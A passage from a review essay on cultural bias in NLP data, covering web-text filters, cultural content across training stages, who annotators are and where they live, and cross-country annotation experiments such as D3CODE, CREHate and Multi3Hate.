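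This is good evidence against a large general harm, but the design could miss a smaller one. The largest models had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before the researchers applied the filters to the last 63 billion, less than 1% of the total. The filters also kept the same share of the text in every language, so they could not shrink Portuguese relative to English. They could have shifted the Portuguese text from Angola to Brazil, but an average score would hardly change as a result.

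*propella-1* (2026) compared six European languages in FineWeb-2 and found that levels of quality and commercial content differed between them, so a single cut-off score could be too strict for one language and too lenient for another. Keeping a fixed share of the text in each language avoids this problem. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment with a cruder filter, which kept only the image-caption pairs whose captions were in English. This reduced a model's cultural understanding but raised its scores on Western-centric benchmarks.

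Other filters target harmful text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four of them on English web pages: a list of slurs, a list of sexual words and two classifiers that detect toxic language. Most strikingly, the sexual word list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central American people or countries, against 46.4% for Western Europe. They conclude that the filters disproportionately remove mentions of marginalized groups.

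The data do not establish this for regions. The researchers calculated these rates only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The 99.3% is therefore one filter's share of the flagged Central American sentences, and it does not measure how many of all such sentences a developer would lose. The other filters also show no consistent bias against non-Western regions. The slur list, for example, flagged 15.1% of the Western European sentences and 0.2% of the Central American ones. The audit gives stronger evidence that the filters discard usable text. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged, although the sample deliberately included many on which the systems disagreed.

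### Cultural content after pretraining

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, argue that cultural content declines as training proceeds. They used a language model, Command A, to tag 5.6 million items by subject, task, place and type of cultural content. An item counted as cultural if it involved, for example, local customs, social values or stereotypes, or even just a local food or currency.

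| Dataset | Purpose | Items tagged | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instructions | 1.51 million | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Step-by-step reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Instructions from a multilingual community | 134,000 | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preferences from a multilingual community | 8,010 | 50.3% |
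| ShareLM | Real conversations with chatbots | 2.91 million | 23.9% |

The percentages include Western culture, so a question about Thanksgiving counts as much as one about Diwali. The place tags give a better idea of whose culture appears, because they record the place a text is about, while the regions in FineWeb-CLaR are based on its web address. Among the cultural documents in CulturaX with a place tag, the United States accounts for 18.1% of those in English, followed by India (8.3%) and the United Kingdom (4.5%). Spain accounts for 31.5% of those in Spanish and Mexico for 13.5%, though Mexico has more than twice as many people. In Portuguese, the former colony has the larger share, with Brazil at 74.1% and Portugal at 10.7%. Egypt has the largest share in Arabic, at 18.7%.

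Across all languages, India is the most common place in both the pretraining set and the instruction set. Only one African and one South American country appear among the top 50 places in CulturaX. The sampling probably explains part of this, because Sahu and colleagues took 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each other language. This favors India, which has many written languages, over the Spanish-speaking countries, which all share one sample of 10,000.

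The totals show a large drop after pretraining but not a steady decline. Sahu and colleagues write that preference data has less cultural content than instruction data, yet their own totals show more, 17.9% against 12.1%. Their figures by subject help to explain the discrepancy. (The table leaves out conversation, which makes up under 1% of each set.)

| Subject | Share of pretraining set | Share of instruction set | Cultural: pretraining | Cultural: instructions | Cultural: preferences |
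|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 41.2% | 16.3% | 74.2% | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Humanities and arts | 13.2% | 8.1% | 88.3% | 49.0% | 35.7% |
| Social sciences | 13.0% | 3.6% | 87.3% | 39.5% | 32.2% |
| Technology | 10.5% | 7.9% | 17.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Law | 8.2% | 0.7% | 58.4% | 20.9% | 14.6% |
| Medicine | 7.3% | 2.1% | 30.2% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| Finance | 5.1% | 2.0% | 50.9% | 7.5% | 6.2% |
| Sciences | 1.3% | 8.6% | 15.0% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
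| Mathematics | 0.1% | 42.1% | 18.3% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| Code | 0.0% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

In most subjects, the preference set has a smaller cultural share than the instruction set. Its overall cultural share is higher because mathematics makes up only 4% of it, compared with 42% of the instruction set. If the preference set had the instruction set's mix of subjects, about 10% of it would be cultural.

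The same method can divide up the fall from 65% in pretraining to 12% in the instruction set. Applying the pretraining rates to the instruction set's mix of subjects gives a total of about 35%, while applying the instruction set's rates to the pretraining mix gives about 26%. The change of subjects therefore accounts for between 14 and 30 of the 53 points lost, depending on which change comes first, and lower rates within subjects account for the rest. The 35% is the less certain figure because it depends on a rate from only 606 mathematical web documents, applied to almost half of the instruction set.

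The subject mix matters even more for the reasoning set, which is 89% mathematics. If each subject had the same rate of cultural content as in the instruction set, about 3.5% of the reasoning set would be cultural. The change of subjects explains roughly three-quarters of the fall from 12.1% to 0.8%.

The drop within subjects after pretraining is probably smaller than the table suggests. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole pretraining documents, up to 5,000 tokens, but only the prompts in post-training data. A long article has many more chances to mention a festival or a currency than a one-line request. They reasonably expect a cultural prompt to get a cultural answer, but a prompt that names no country, such as a request to plan a wedding, can also get a cultural answer.

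Sampling languages equally may also have raised the pretraining figure, since the cultural share grew as the first languages after English were added and then levelled off. The researchers excluded code and tool-use tasks from the instruction set before tagging it, which raised that set's cultural share and so affected the comparison in the opposite direction.

Comparing post-training sets with one another avoids the difference between documents and prompts. The Aya Dataset and PRISM both have far more cultural content than the widely used sets with the same purpose, so post-training data can include more of it, depending on whom developers ask and what they ask for. Real users' conversations are about twice as cultural as the instruction set, which suggests that the instruction set underrepresents the cultural content people want from chatbots. All these comparisons rely on a tag that human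 annotators often disagreed on, and none follows a single model through its own training data.

### Does more text about a culture mean more knowledge of it?

Several studies have compared what models write about cultures with how often those cultures appear in training text. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) examined model answers about food and clothing for 110 cultures. For cultures that appear more often in the pretraining text, a higher share of the answers tended to be memorized, meaning that the text links the item to that culture in particular.

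The United States was an exception. It is among the most frequent cultures in the text, but only 3% of the model's answers about it counted as memorized, while nearly 96% consisted of items that the model associated loosely with many cultures. The researchers think this is probably because items from very frequent cultures also appear in answers about rarer ones. If so, the model defaults to a dominant culture when it knows little about another.

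Word counts can be a poor measure of how much a model has had the chance to learn. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) grouped Arab names, foods and places by their frequency in a large web collection, then tested whether models preferred them to Western alternatives in sentences about Arab culture. In Arabic, models did worst on the most frequent items, though they might be expected to know those best. In English, a similar problem arose for names and places whose spelling has other meanings. When a name is also an ordinary noun, the word may occur millions of times and a model may still learn little about the name.

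In *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), models often answered factual questions about China, India and Japan better than questions about Germany or Spain, even though they performed worse in non-Western languages. Their accuracy therefore did not divide neatly between Western and non-Western countries. GPT-4, now an old model, scored nearly 80% on questions about each of the United States, China and India. India's score is consistent with its high rank among the Culture Funnel's place tags, but the test covers facts about nations, not everyday customs.

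A model may also fail to use cultural facts it has learned. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, which answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. When the question specified Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there. More Japanese training text would not necessarily correct this, since the model had already learned the fact.

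These studies support a loose link between how often a culture appears in training text and how much a model knows about it, but the evidence is mostly correlational. Cultures that appear often on the web also tend to have more people, more money and more material in English, any of which could help a model learn about them. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of text about a given culture. The filter experiments by Sabolčec and colleagues come closest, but they varied the quality score of the text, not how much of it described each place.

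## Records of who annotates and whose instructions they follow

People in one country often label text from another, so a text's origin does not show who labeled it. The annotators are also harder to trace than the text. AtlasNLP identified the institutions behind nearly every dataset, but papers seldom name the countries their annotators come from.

### What papers report about annotators

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often papers on natural language processing (NLP) describe their annotators. The study searched titles and abstracts from the field's main conferences and one journal, from 2018 to 2025, for 34 terms such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation". The search found 1,995 papers, of which 1,603 contained annotation that could be analysed, with 2,667 separate tasks. A task is one set of instructions applied to one set of data,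 so if annotators label the same posts for sentiment and then, under new instructions, for political stance, that counts as two tasks.

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper in full and filled in a form with 26 categories, including recruitment, pay and country of residence. To test it, two people separately hand-coded each of 72 tasks from 41 other papers, then settled their disagreements. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61), and the two human coders matched each other 79.2% of the time (0.59). This comparison slightly favors the model, which matched the coders' original answers only 74.8% of the time. The model is still accurate enough for averages over thousands of tasks, but not for judging a single paper.

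Papers reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks but gave the annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0%. Countries were rarer still.

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of recruitment | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Annotation guidelines released | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Training given | 12.9% | 21.0% |
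| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |

The high figure for recruitment gives little information about where annotators are from, because a paper counted as reporting recruitment if it placed them in a broad group, such as crowdworkers, students or the paper's own authors, and none of these groups implies a country. The standard for residence was also lenient, because the model counted indirect evidence, such as a statement that annotators lived in "an English-speaking country".

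The figure for origin (country of birth) represents 4 tasks in the earlier period and 56 in the later one, and is among the least certain. The model's answers differed from the settled ones on about 3% of the hand-coded tasks, which is as large as the rate being measured. The human coders disagreed with each other on about 11%, and their alpha was slightly below zero. Alpha can fall this low when nearly every answer is "no", because two coders would then almost always agree by chance. The rate could therefore be wrong by several points, but it is clear that the great majority of papers leave out country of origin.

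Reporting was no more complete overall in papers on subjects such as hate speech and humour, where an annotator's background matters most. These papers mentioned native speakers somewhat more often, but still in fewer than 35% of cases.

In many cases the researchers probably had the information. *SCOOTER* (2025), a study in which people judged manipulated images, notes that the recruitment platform Prolific lets researchers export participants' country of birth, country of residence and nationality. Publishing a table of these would take minutes. Privacy is a better reason than effort for leaving them out, especially if the team is so small that readers could identify its members. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn against collecting sensitive details that a study doesn't need.

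### The 2022 checklist

In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data, annotation and ethics. To see whether reporting improved, Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by dividing the number of details reported by the number that applied to it. They then fitted the equation

score = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *P* + *d* × *t* × *P*,

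where *t* is time in years and *P* is 0 before 2022 and 1 from 2022 on. The coefficient *b* is the trend before the checklist. If *t* counts years from 2022, *c* is any jump in that year, and *d* is any change in the trend afterwards. Setting *P* to 0 throughout extends the old trend past 2022, giving a rough prediction of what would have happened without the checklist.

Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, increased modestly in 2022, and then grew more slowly than expected from the earlier trend. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. They suggest that the checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading, since it drew on a checklist that another major conference had introduced in 2021.

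Another possible explanation is a change in the kind of work being published. Studies that ask people to grade a model's output became much more common after 2022, and they report less about their annotators than studies that build datasets. But scores levelled off at about the same time for both kinds of study, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

The slowdown is not good evidence that the checklist failed, either. Four years is a short period for projecting a trend, a score that cannot exceed 1 has to level off eventually, and the checklist papers had no comparable group to be measured against. The score is also of little use for studying countries in particular, because it counts annotators' origin and residence only for tasks on subjective or social topics, which about a fifth of the papers cover. The separate rate for residence rose slightly, which could be due to chance, and the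 rate for origin rose from almost zero but remained very low.

### Where recruitment platforms find people

When a paper doesn't say which country its annotators are from, the next best clue is who works on the recruitment platform. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, 53.0% of respondents had used Prolific and 47.0% had used Mechanical Turk. More than half of them worked in Europe, so the ranking might differ elsewhere.

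Mechanical Turk's workforce became more American over time. *Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (2010) found that about 50% of workers came from the United States and 40% from India. According to Pew Research Center, surveys in early 2016 found that 80% came from the United States, 16% from India and 4% from all other countries. Pew adds that people posting tasks commonly required workers to live in the United States, so the pool for a given task could be narrower than the platform's whole workforce.

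A worker's recorded country may also be false. A Mechanical Turk worker writing for Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers describe their own jobs, says that some people sell their accounts, and objects that others usually blame workers outside the United States but not the American sellers. The writer had never met a buyer. Nobody seems to know how common such sales are, but each one could let someone abroad work under an American profile.

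*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports the newest figures for Prolific, with 101,954 active workers in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada. Relative to population, the United Kingdom has about two and a half times as many as the United States. Prolific's undated sales page, *Get high-quality, 100% human data in minutes*, advertises more than 300,000 participants and a presence in over 38 countries, but offers nationally representative samples only for the United States and the United Kingdom.

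Who ends up in a Prolific sample depends on the filters the researcher sets. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think of the hidden instructions given to chatbots, recruited adults through Prolific who were fluent in English and had used a chatbot, and it mentions no restriction by country. Its 109 participants came from 19 countries, but 56% were from the United Kingdom or the United States. Another 8.3% were from South Africa and 2.8% (three people) were from India.

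Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, set much tighter filters. They built a dataset of 1,633 pairs of a sentence and a person or group it mentions, such as Donald Trump, women or religious people. Annotators rated how trustworthy, sociable and competent the writer seemed to consider the target. The researchers limited both country of birth and country of residence to nine countries where most people speak English, including Belize and Barbados but not India, Nigeria or South Africa. They also required English as a first language and a near-perfect approval record on at least 500 earlier tasks, later raising that minimum to 2,000 tasks. Of the 210 annotators, 86% were born in the United States or the United Kingdom.

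Ayesh and colleagues acknowledge that most of their annotators come from English-speaking parts of the "Global North", and they describe the ratings as a baseline for English-speaking populations. That description is still too broad, because the pool includes so few people from Africa or South Asia. The American annotators suit the material, which is mostly posts about American politics, but the many British annotators suit it less well.

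Researchers cannot use filters to recruit people who are not on the platform. The *SCOOTER* study had few Asian citizens and few speakers of Asian languages among its participants. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compared how English, German and Chinese speakers on Prolific reacted when a chatbot corrected a false statement. The Chinese speakers reported more education than the other groups. The researchers tried to balance the groups in early trials but could not find enough Chinese participants to do so on a larger scale. The groups responded differently, but education, rather than language or culture, could account for some of the difference.

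NLP research relies less on crowdsourcing platforms than it used to. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that crowdworkers did 46.7% of annotation tasks in 2018–2021 but only 25.0% in 2022–2025. The share done by other identified groups, such as students, experts and hired assistants, rose from 32.2% to 53.1%. Many of these annotators presumably live near the researchers, in which case annotation is increasingly done where the universities and companies that make datasets are located.

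### The raters behind preference data

Companies that build chatbots hire more raters and disclose less about them. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was an early exception. It reported the labellers' nationalities, and many were Filipino or Bangladeshi. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions these labellers followed and answered their questions about borderline cases.

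Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, maintain that most data annotation workers live in the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America), but concede that reliable estimates are hard to find because statistics on annotators are often proprietary. Most of the researchers worked at Google, so this complaint comes partly from inside the industry. Prolific lists Google as a customer, but the list does not show who rated what.

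Academic teams have been more open. *PRISM-X* (2026) gives country tables for PRISM, a preference dataset with deliberately broad recruitment, and for a follow-up study with some of the same people. PRISM had 1,500 participants from 75 countries, but 22.5% were born in the United States and 19.5% in the United Kingdom. The follow-up had 530 participants from 52 countries, and 42% were again born in one of those two countries. The number of countries in a dataset is therefore a poor measure of how evenly it represents them.

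If the claim about the Global South is right, the annotators of commercial data may be mostly non-Western, unlike those in many academic studies, who look too Western as a group. A mostly non-Western commercial workforce would seem to solve the problem of Western over-representation or even reverse it. Smart and colleagues raise the possibility of a reversal, an "inverse WEIRD" effect in which people in poorer countries judge photographs, posts and videos that come largely from richer ones.

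### Whose standard a label carries

*Discipline and Label* also contains the main argument against reading labels this way. The people who pay for annotation choose the categories and write the instructions, and annotators seldom have a way to challenge either. Smart and colleagues give the example of race and gender, for which technologists in WEIRD countries typically write the instructions and, for legal and policy reasons, use their own governments' census categories. A worker in another country then applies these categories to photographs of strangers, even if people there divide the population quite differently.

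Quality checks can move labels further from the workers' own opinions and closer to the requester's. Requesters often include some items for which they have already chosen answers they consider correct, and compare each worker's answers with these. Workers who differ too often may lose their pay or their place on the project, and the requester may exclude their labels from the dataset. A dataset labelled entirely in Kenya or the Philippines could therefore still reflect the standards of a requester in California.

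The invented example from the first section shows how little conformity this takes. Suppose that 40% of non-Western people would call a comment offensive, that every annotator is non-Western, and that the guidelines, written in the West, class the comment as offensive. If a share *g* of the annotators follow the guidelines and the rest follow their own judgement, the share who answer "offensive" is

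*g* + (1 − *g*) × 40%.

Suppose 40% of annotators would call a text offensive unprompted, and the guidelines say to label it "offensive". If a share *g* of annotators follow the guidelines whatever their own opinion, and the rest answer as they would have unprompted, the share answering "offensive" is 0.4 + 0.6*g*. This exceeds half when *g* is more than one sixth. If half of the annotators follow the guidelines, 70% will answer "offensive", and the majority label will contradict what most of them would have said unprompted. Guidelines also make differences between countries look smaller. If two pools have opinions that differ by 20 points, but the same instructions and the same *g*, their answers will differ by only 20 × (1 − *g*) points.

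Workers who depend on the income have more reason to conform. *Demographics of Mechanical Turk* found that significantly more workers in India than in the United States used the site as a primary source of income, so losing pay for a rejected task would have mattered more to them. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, reviewed 143 papers on digital work and described low pay, unfair conditions and little recognition. These conditions make it financially risky to disagree openly with a requester, but they don't prove that poorer workers suppress their own judgement.

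Some evidence suggests that instructions change labels even when the annotators stay the same. Smart and colleagues describe an experiment on posts written in Black American English, which annotators tend to rate as more toxic than other posts. The bias reportedly disappeared when the researchers told annotators that a post resembled this dialect. The annotators may have understood the posts better, or they may have wanted to avoid appearing racist.

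### How much the guidelines leave open

Guidelines rarely settle every case, and an annotator's background can influence the rest. In a 2023 paper that Kunilovskaya and colleagues present as a model of good reporting, Haber and colleagues studied online attacks in social media comments from Singapore. They hired 14 annotators, of whom 11 were Indonesian, two were Malaysian and one declined to say. They trained the annotators and told them to apply extensive guidelines instead of their personal beliefs. Even so, the three annotators assigned to each comment all agreed on whether it contained an attack in only 49.4% of cases.

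Annotators for the warmth and competence dataset also had some freedom within the researchers' controls. Ayesh and colleagues labelled 229 fairly clear sentences themselves and gave each annotator some of them. If an annotator's labels differed from theirs on more than 20%, they reviewed all of that person's work and typically discarded it. They told annotators not to let their political views affect the scores, but also told them to trust their instincts and said that other readings could be valid. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 for trust, 0.50 for sociability and 0.30 for competence, so the researchers' standard constrained the ratings but still left room for disagreement, especially about competence.

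Disagreement of this kind shows that guidelines leave room for judgement, but not that annotators judge differently because of their nationality. Careless work and ambiguous comments also produce disagreement. To separate these causes, researchers need to give the same items and instructions to people in several countries.

The argument is strongest for tasks where a requester defines a category and checks the answers against it, as in content moderation. It is weaker where raters choose the answer they prefer and nobody marks the choice as wrong, since their own tastes then have more influence. Much commercial preference rating probably falls between the two, because companies can give raters detailed rules about what makes an answer helpful or harmful.

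Chinese and Indian institutions also make many datasets, so requesters are not always Western. An Indian team that hires Indian annotators may apply a local standard throughout, or it may translate American guidelines and so apply the American standard. Readers can check which only if they can see the guidelines, and NLP papers released usable ones for 34.1% of tasks.

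## Experiments in which people from different countries label the same text

If Indian annotators call 45% of a set of Indian posts offensive and American annotators call 30% of a set of American posts offensive, the Indian posts may be harsher, the Indian annotators' instructions may be stricter, or the Indian annotators may object to more. Having both groups rate the same posts under the same instructions rules out the first two explanations, so any remaining difference comes from the annotators. This experiment measures the difference in opinion between groups, which is the second bracket of the error formula in the first section.

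The groups may still differ in more than culture, for example in age, command of English or the website that recruited them. Their labels will also differ by chance, since even two groups of five people from the same town seldom give identical labels. The more careful experiments therefore compare disagreement between countries with disagreement between groups formed without regard to country.

### D3CODE

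In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English social media comments for offensiveness. They grouped the countries into eight regions, with more than 500 people in each. The 4,554 comments came from two toxicity datasets published by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Half of the set consisted mostly of comments on which the original annotators had disagreed, another 40% mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the remaining 10% expressed a moral sentiment.

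Each participant rated 35 of these comments on a five-point scale, from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". An early version of the companion paper, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), specifies that three people from every region rated each set of 35, so every region judged the same material. The researchers also had participants rate five control comments they considered harmless, and excluded anyone who found one of them offensive. This removes careless raters but may also remove some unusually strict raters.

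In the published version of the companion paper, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) report average ratings, on a scale starting at zero, of 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). The highest and lowest regional averages are only about 0.3 standard deviations apart, so the ratings from any two regions overlap heavily. Still, 25 of the 28 pairs of regions differed significantly, and the regional effect remained after the researchers adjusted separately for age, gender and social status.

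Offence ratings didn't divide neatly between Western and non-Western regions. Raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian sphere (India and Singapore) found more offence than those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania, but raters in the Sinosphere found as little as those in Oceania. Countries culturally closer to the United States gave lower ratings on average, but the relationship was not significant (*p* = 0.18) unless the researchers left out China, whose raters gave the lowest scores. China's pool was unusual, with two-thirds of its raters aged 30 to 50, so its scores may reflect the makeup of the pool as much as the country.

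Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the rest used their own understanding. As predicted in the previous section, shared guidelines made differences between countries look smaller. The F statistic, which compares variation between regions with variation within them, was 15.2 with the definition and 19.0 without it. Most of the regional difference remained, but the definition was only one sentence, and commercial guidelines can be much longer.

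Some comments received opposite majority labels in different regions. Davani and colleagues give three examples:

| Comment | Offensive | Not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Blames feminism for transgender students and athletes | Arab countries, Latin America, North America, Oceania | Indian sphere, Sinosphere, Sub-Saharan Africa, Western Europe |
| Asks whether Americans' growing support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law | Arab countries, Indian sphere, Latin America, North America | Oceania, Sinosphere, Sub-Saharan Africa, Western Europe |
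| Mocks Trump supporters for defending a Christian "child predator" | Indian sphere, Latin America, Oceania, Sub-Saharan Africa | Arab countries, North America, Sinosphere, Western Europe |

North America and Western Europe disagree on the first two examples, so "Western" annotators would not have been a uniform group here either. But the examples are weak evidence of regional opinion, because a region's label can depend on as few as three people. If exactly half the people in every region found a comment offensive, three raters per region would still split the eight regions four against four 27% of the time. Among thousands of divisive comments, many such splits will occur by chance, and these three examples are among the most extreme.

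Participants could also answer that they did not understand a comment. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe gave this answer most often, for about 6% of comments, compared with 4% in the Indian sphere, 3% in the Arab countries and Latin America, and 2% in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa. Men gave it less often than women, and the African pool had more men than the Oceanian one, but this would account for less than half a percentage point of the four-point gap between the two regions.

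Vietnamese and Ghanaian raters probably did not understand American comments better than Canadian raters did. Native speakers may be quicker to notice that a comment lacks context, while raters who have just told a recruiter that their English is excellent may be reluctant to admit confusion. If some of these raters guessed instead, part of the regional difference in ratings reflects misunderstanding. The researchers removed the "do not understand" answers before their main analyses, but any guesses would have remained in the data.

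### Agreement within a region and across regions

Average ratings show whether one region is stricter than another. To find out whether people in a region also share a distinctive view of particular comments, Davani and colleagues used a measure called GAI:

GAI = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else.

Both quantities work like Krippendorff's alpha, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. A GAI above 1 means members of the group agree with one another more than with outsiders.

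| Region | Agreement within | Agreement with others | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab countries | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Indian sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Only the top three ratios remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The ratios also make the differences sound larger than they are. Sub-Saharan Africa's 1.36 means that its raters agreed with one another 36% more than with outsiders, but the agreement scores were only about 0.14 and 0.10. Two raters from the region chosen at random would still disagree about these comments nearly as often as chance would predict. No region has anything like a common standard that a dataset builder could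 capture by hiring a few residents.

The choice of comments explains some of this disagreement. In *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues (2019) analysed 5,665 ratings of 1,133 comments and found that people tend to agree more at the ends of a hate scale than in the middle. Many of the comments in D3CODE were deliberately chosen from the middle. In an ordinary stream of comments, many would be plainly harmless, so agreement would probably be higher both within and across regions.

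The Sinosphere's ratio of 1.00 could mean that its raters think like everyone else, or equally that Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese raters have little in common with one another, in which case the region was a poor grouping. Other regional results depend heavily on one country. India supplied 80% of the raters in the Indian sphere, and Canada supplied 69% of those in North America.

The researchers also sorted participants into six clusters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. One cluster had a GAI of 1.46, higher than any region, but another had only 0.75, so its members agreed more with outsiders than with one another. Grouping raters by moral values was therefore not consistently better than grouping them by geography.

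### Hate speech in five countries

Two smaller experiments used more raters per country for each item and compared country groups with randomly mixed groups. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built CREHate from 1,580 English posts. They took 980 from an existing, mostly North American dataset and collected 150 each from Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore and South Africa. Five people from each of these four countries and five from the United States labelled every post as hateful or not, and the majority answer within each country became its label.

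For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) translated the English captions of 300 memes so that people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China could label the memes in their own language. At least five people in each country labelled each meme.

| | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Agreement between two random groups | 81% | 79% |
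| Highest pair | Australia and UK, 83.7% | US and Germany, 78% |
| Lowest pair | Singapore and South Africa, 74.0% | US and India, 67% |

The researchers formed the random groups by drawing five annotations at a time from all those an item had received, regardless of nationality. The effect of country is the shortfall from this baseline. It averages about two points in CREHate and five in Multi3Hate, and reaches seven and 12 points, respectively, for the most distant pairs. Both average shortfalls were significant.

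Lee and colleagues emphasize that all five countries agreed on only 56.2% of posts. That emphasis overstates the role of nationality, because five random groups would not always agree either. If pairs of random groups agreed on 81% of posts, and the groups' disagreements split four-to-one and three-to-two in the same proportions as the countries' did, all five groups would agree on about 61% of posts.

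CREHate also recruited annotators on different platforms depending on their country. Australians, Britons and South Africans came from Prolific, Americans from Mechanical Turk and Singaporeans from Tictag. The two lowest agreement scores both involve Singapore, so some of the apparent cultural distance may be a difference between platforms. Bui and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting everyone through Prolific, but they introduced another by showing each country a different translation.

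To address the translation problem, the researchers asked seven bilingual people with ties to both India and the United States why the two countries had disagreed. They attributed 5.2% of the disagreements to language errors, 10.3% to ambiguity, and the rest to matters such as social norms, history or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. This result is some reassurance about the translations, but it is weaker evidence that culture caused the disagreements, because the participants knew that the countries had disagreed, and people asked to explain such a difference can usually think of a cultural reason.

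In CREHate, two of the researchers examined 400 disputed posts and most often attributed the disagreement to sarcasm, followed by personal bias on divisive subjects. Both can also cause disagreement among people from the same country, so neither is specifically cultural.

Agreement between countries varied widely with the subject of the item. In Multi3Hate, pairs of countries agreed on 78% of memes about religion but only 61% of those about transgender people. The United States and China agreed on just 42% of the latter, although this was one of 15 topics and probably included only about 20 memes. In CREHate, countries agreed less on the newly collected posts (76.2%) than on the mostly American ones (80.5%). The new posts contained more local references, such as South African party names, and more opinions about the news. Experiments that use only American material may therefore understate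 how much countries disagree about content from elsewhere.

Chinese raters gave the lowest offensiveness scores in D3CODE but labelled the most items hateful in Multi3Hate, 63% compared with 51% for Americans. D3CODE asked about offensiveness and Multi3Hate about hate speech, and the Chinese raters read English in the first study and Chinese in the second. The studies may also have attracted different kinds of people. Neither result justifies a general claim that Chinese people are more or less tolerant of harsh language.

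Both teams also compared each country's labels with those from models that are now old. GPT-4 matched 80.6% of American labels in CREHate and 74.7% of Singaporean ones. GPT-4o matched 75.8% of American labels for the English memes but only 63.1% of Indian ones. The American labels were the best match in 42 of the 50 combinations of model, language and input. Naming the country in the prompt did not improve the match in either experiment.

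American annotators agreed with one another most in both datasets, which makes their majority labels less noisy and easier to match. Lee and colleagues partly controlled for this by looking only at posts on which all of a country's annotators agreed. On those posts, GPT-4 matched 95.3% of the American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Which groups existing labels match

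Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, asked whose judgements existing datasets resemble. They had volunteers relabel 300 situations from Social Chemistry, a dataset about whether actions are socially acceptable, and 300 statements from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset. The volunteers came through LabintheWild, a site where people take part in studies to learn about themselves. By May 2023 the researchers had 16,299 annotations from 1,096 people in 87 countries.

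For each demographic group, they averaged the members' answers to each item and correlated these averages with the original labels. They concluded that datasets and models align mostly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people, but their figures for countries support a narrower conclusion.

When the researchers grouped people by the country where they had lived longest, the correlation on social acceptability was 0.76 for English-speaking countries, 0.75 for "Confucian" countries (a category for East Asian societies) and only 0.65 for Protestant Europe, which is as Western as any group in the study. When they grouped people by current residence, the Confucian figure fell to 0.68, but Protestant Europe was still lower at 0.63.

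The groups also differed greatly in size. People from English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 annotations for social acceptability, about 28 per situation, while Latin Americans supplied 281, fewer than one per situation. An average of 28 people is a fairly stable measure of a group's opinion, but the answer of one person is not. Random noise in such an answer lowers its correlation with anything else, according to the standard attenuation formula:

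observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the averages × reliability of the labels).

If *k* people rate each item and their agreement is *α*, the reliability of their average is approximately *kα* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*α*). This gives 0.97 for English-speaking countries (*k* = 27.6, *α* = 0.51) and 0.68 for Protestant Europe (*k* = 2.4, *α* = 0.48).

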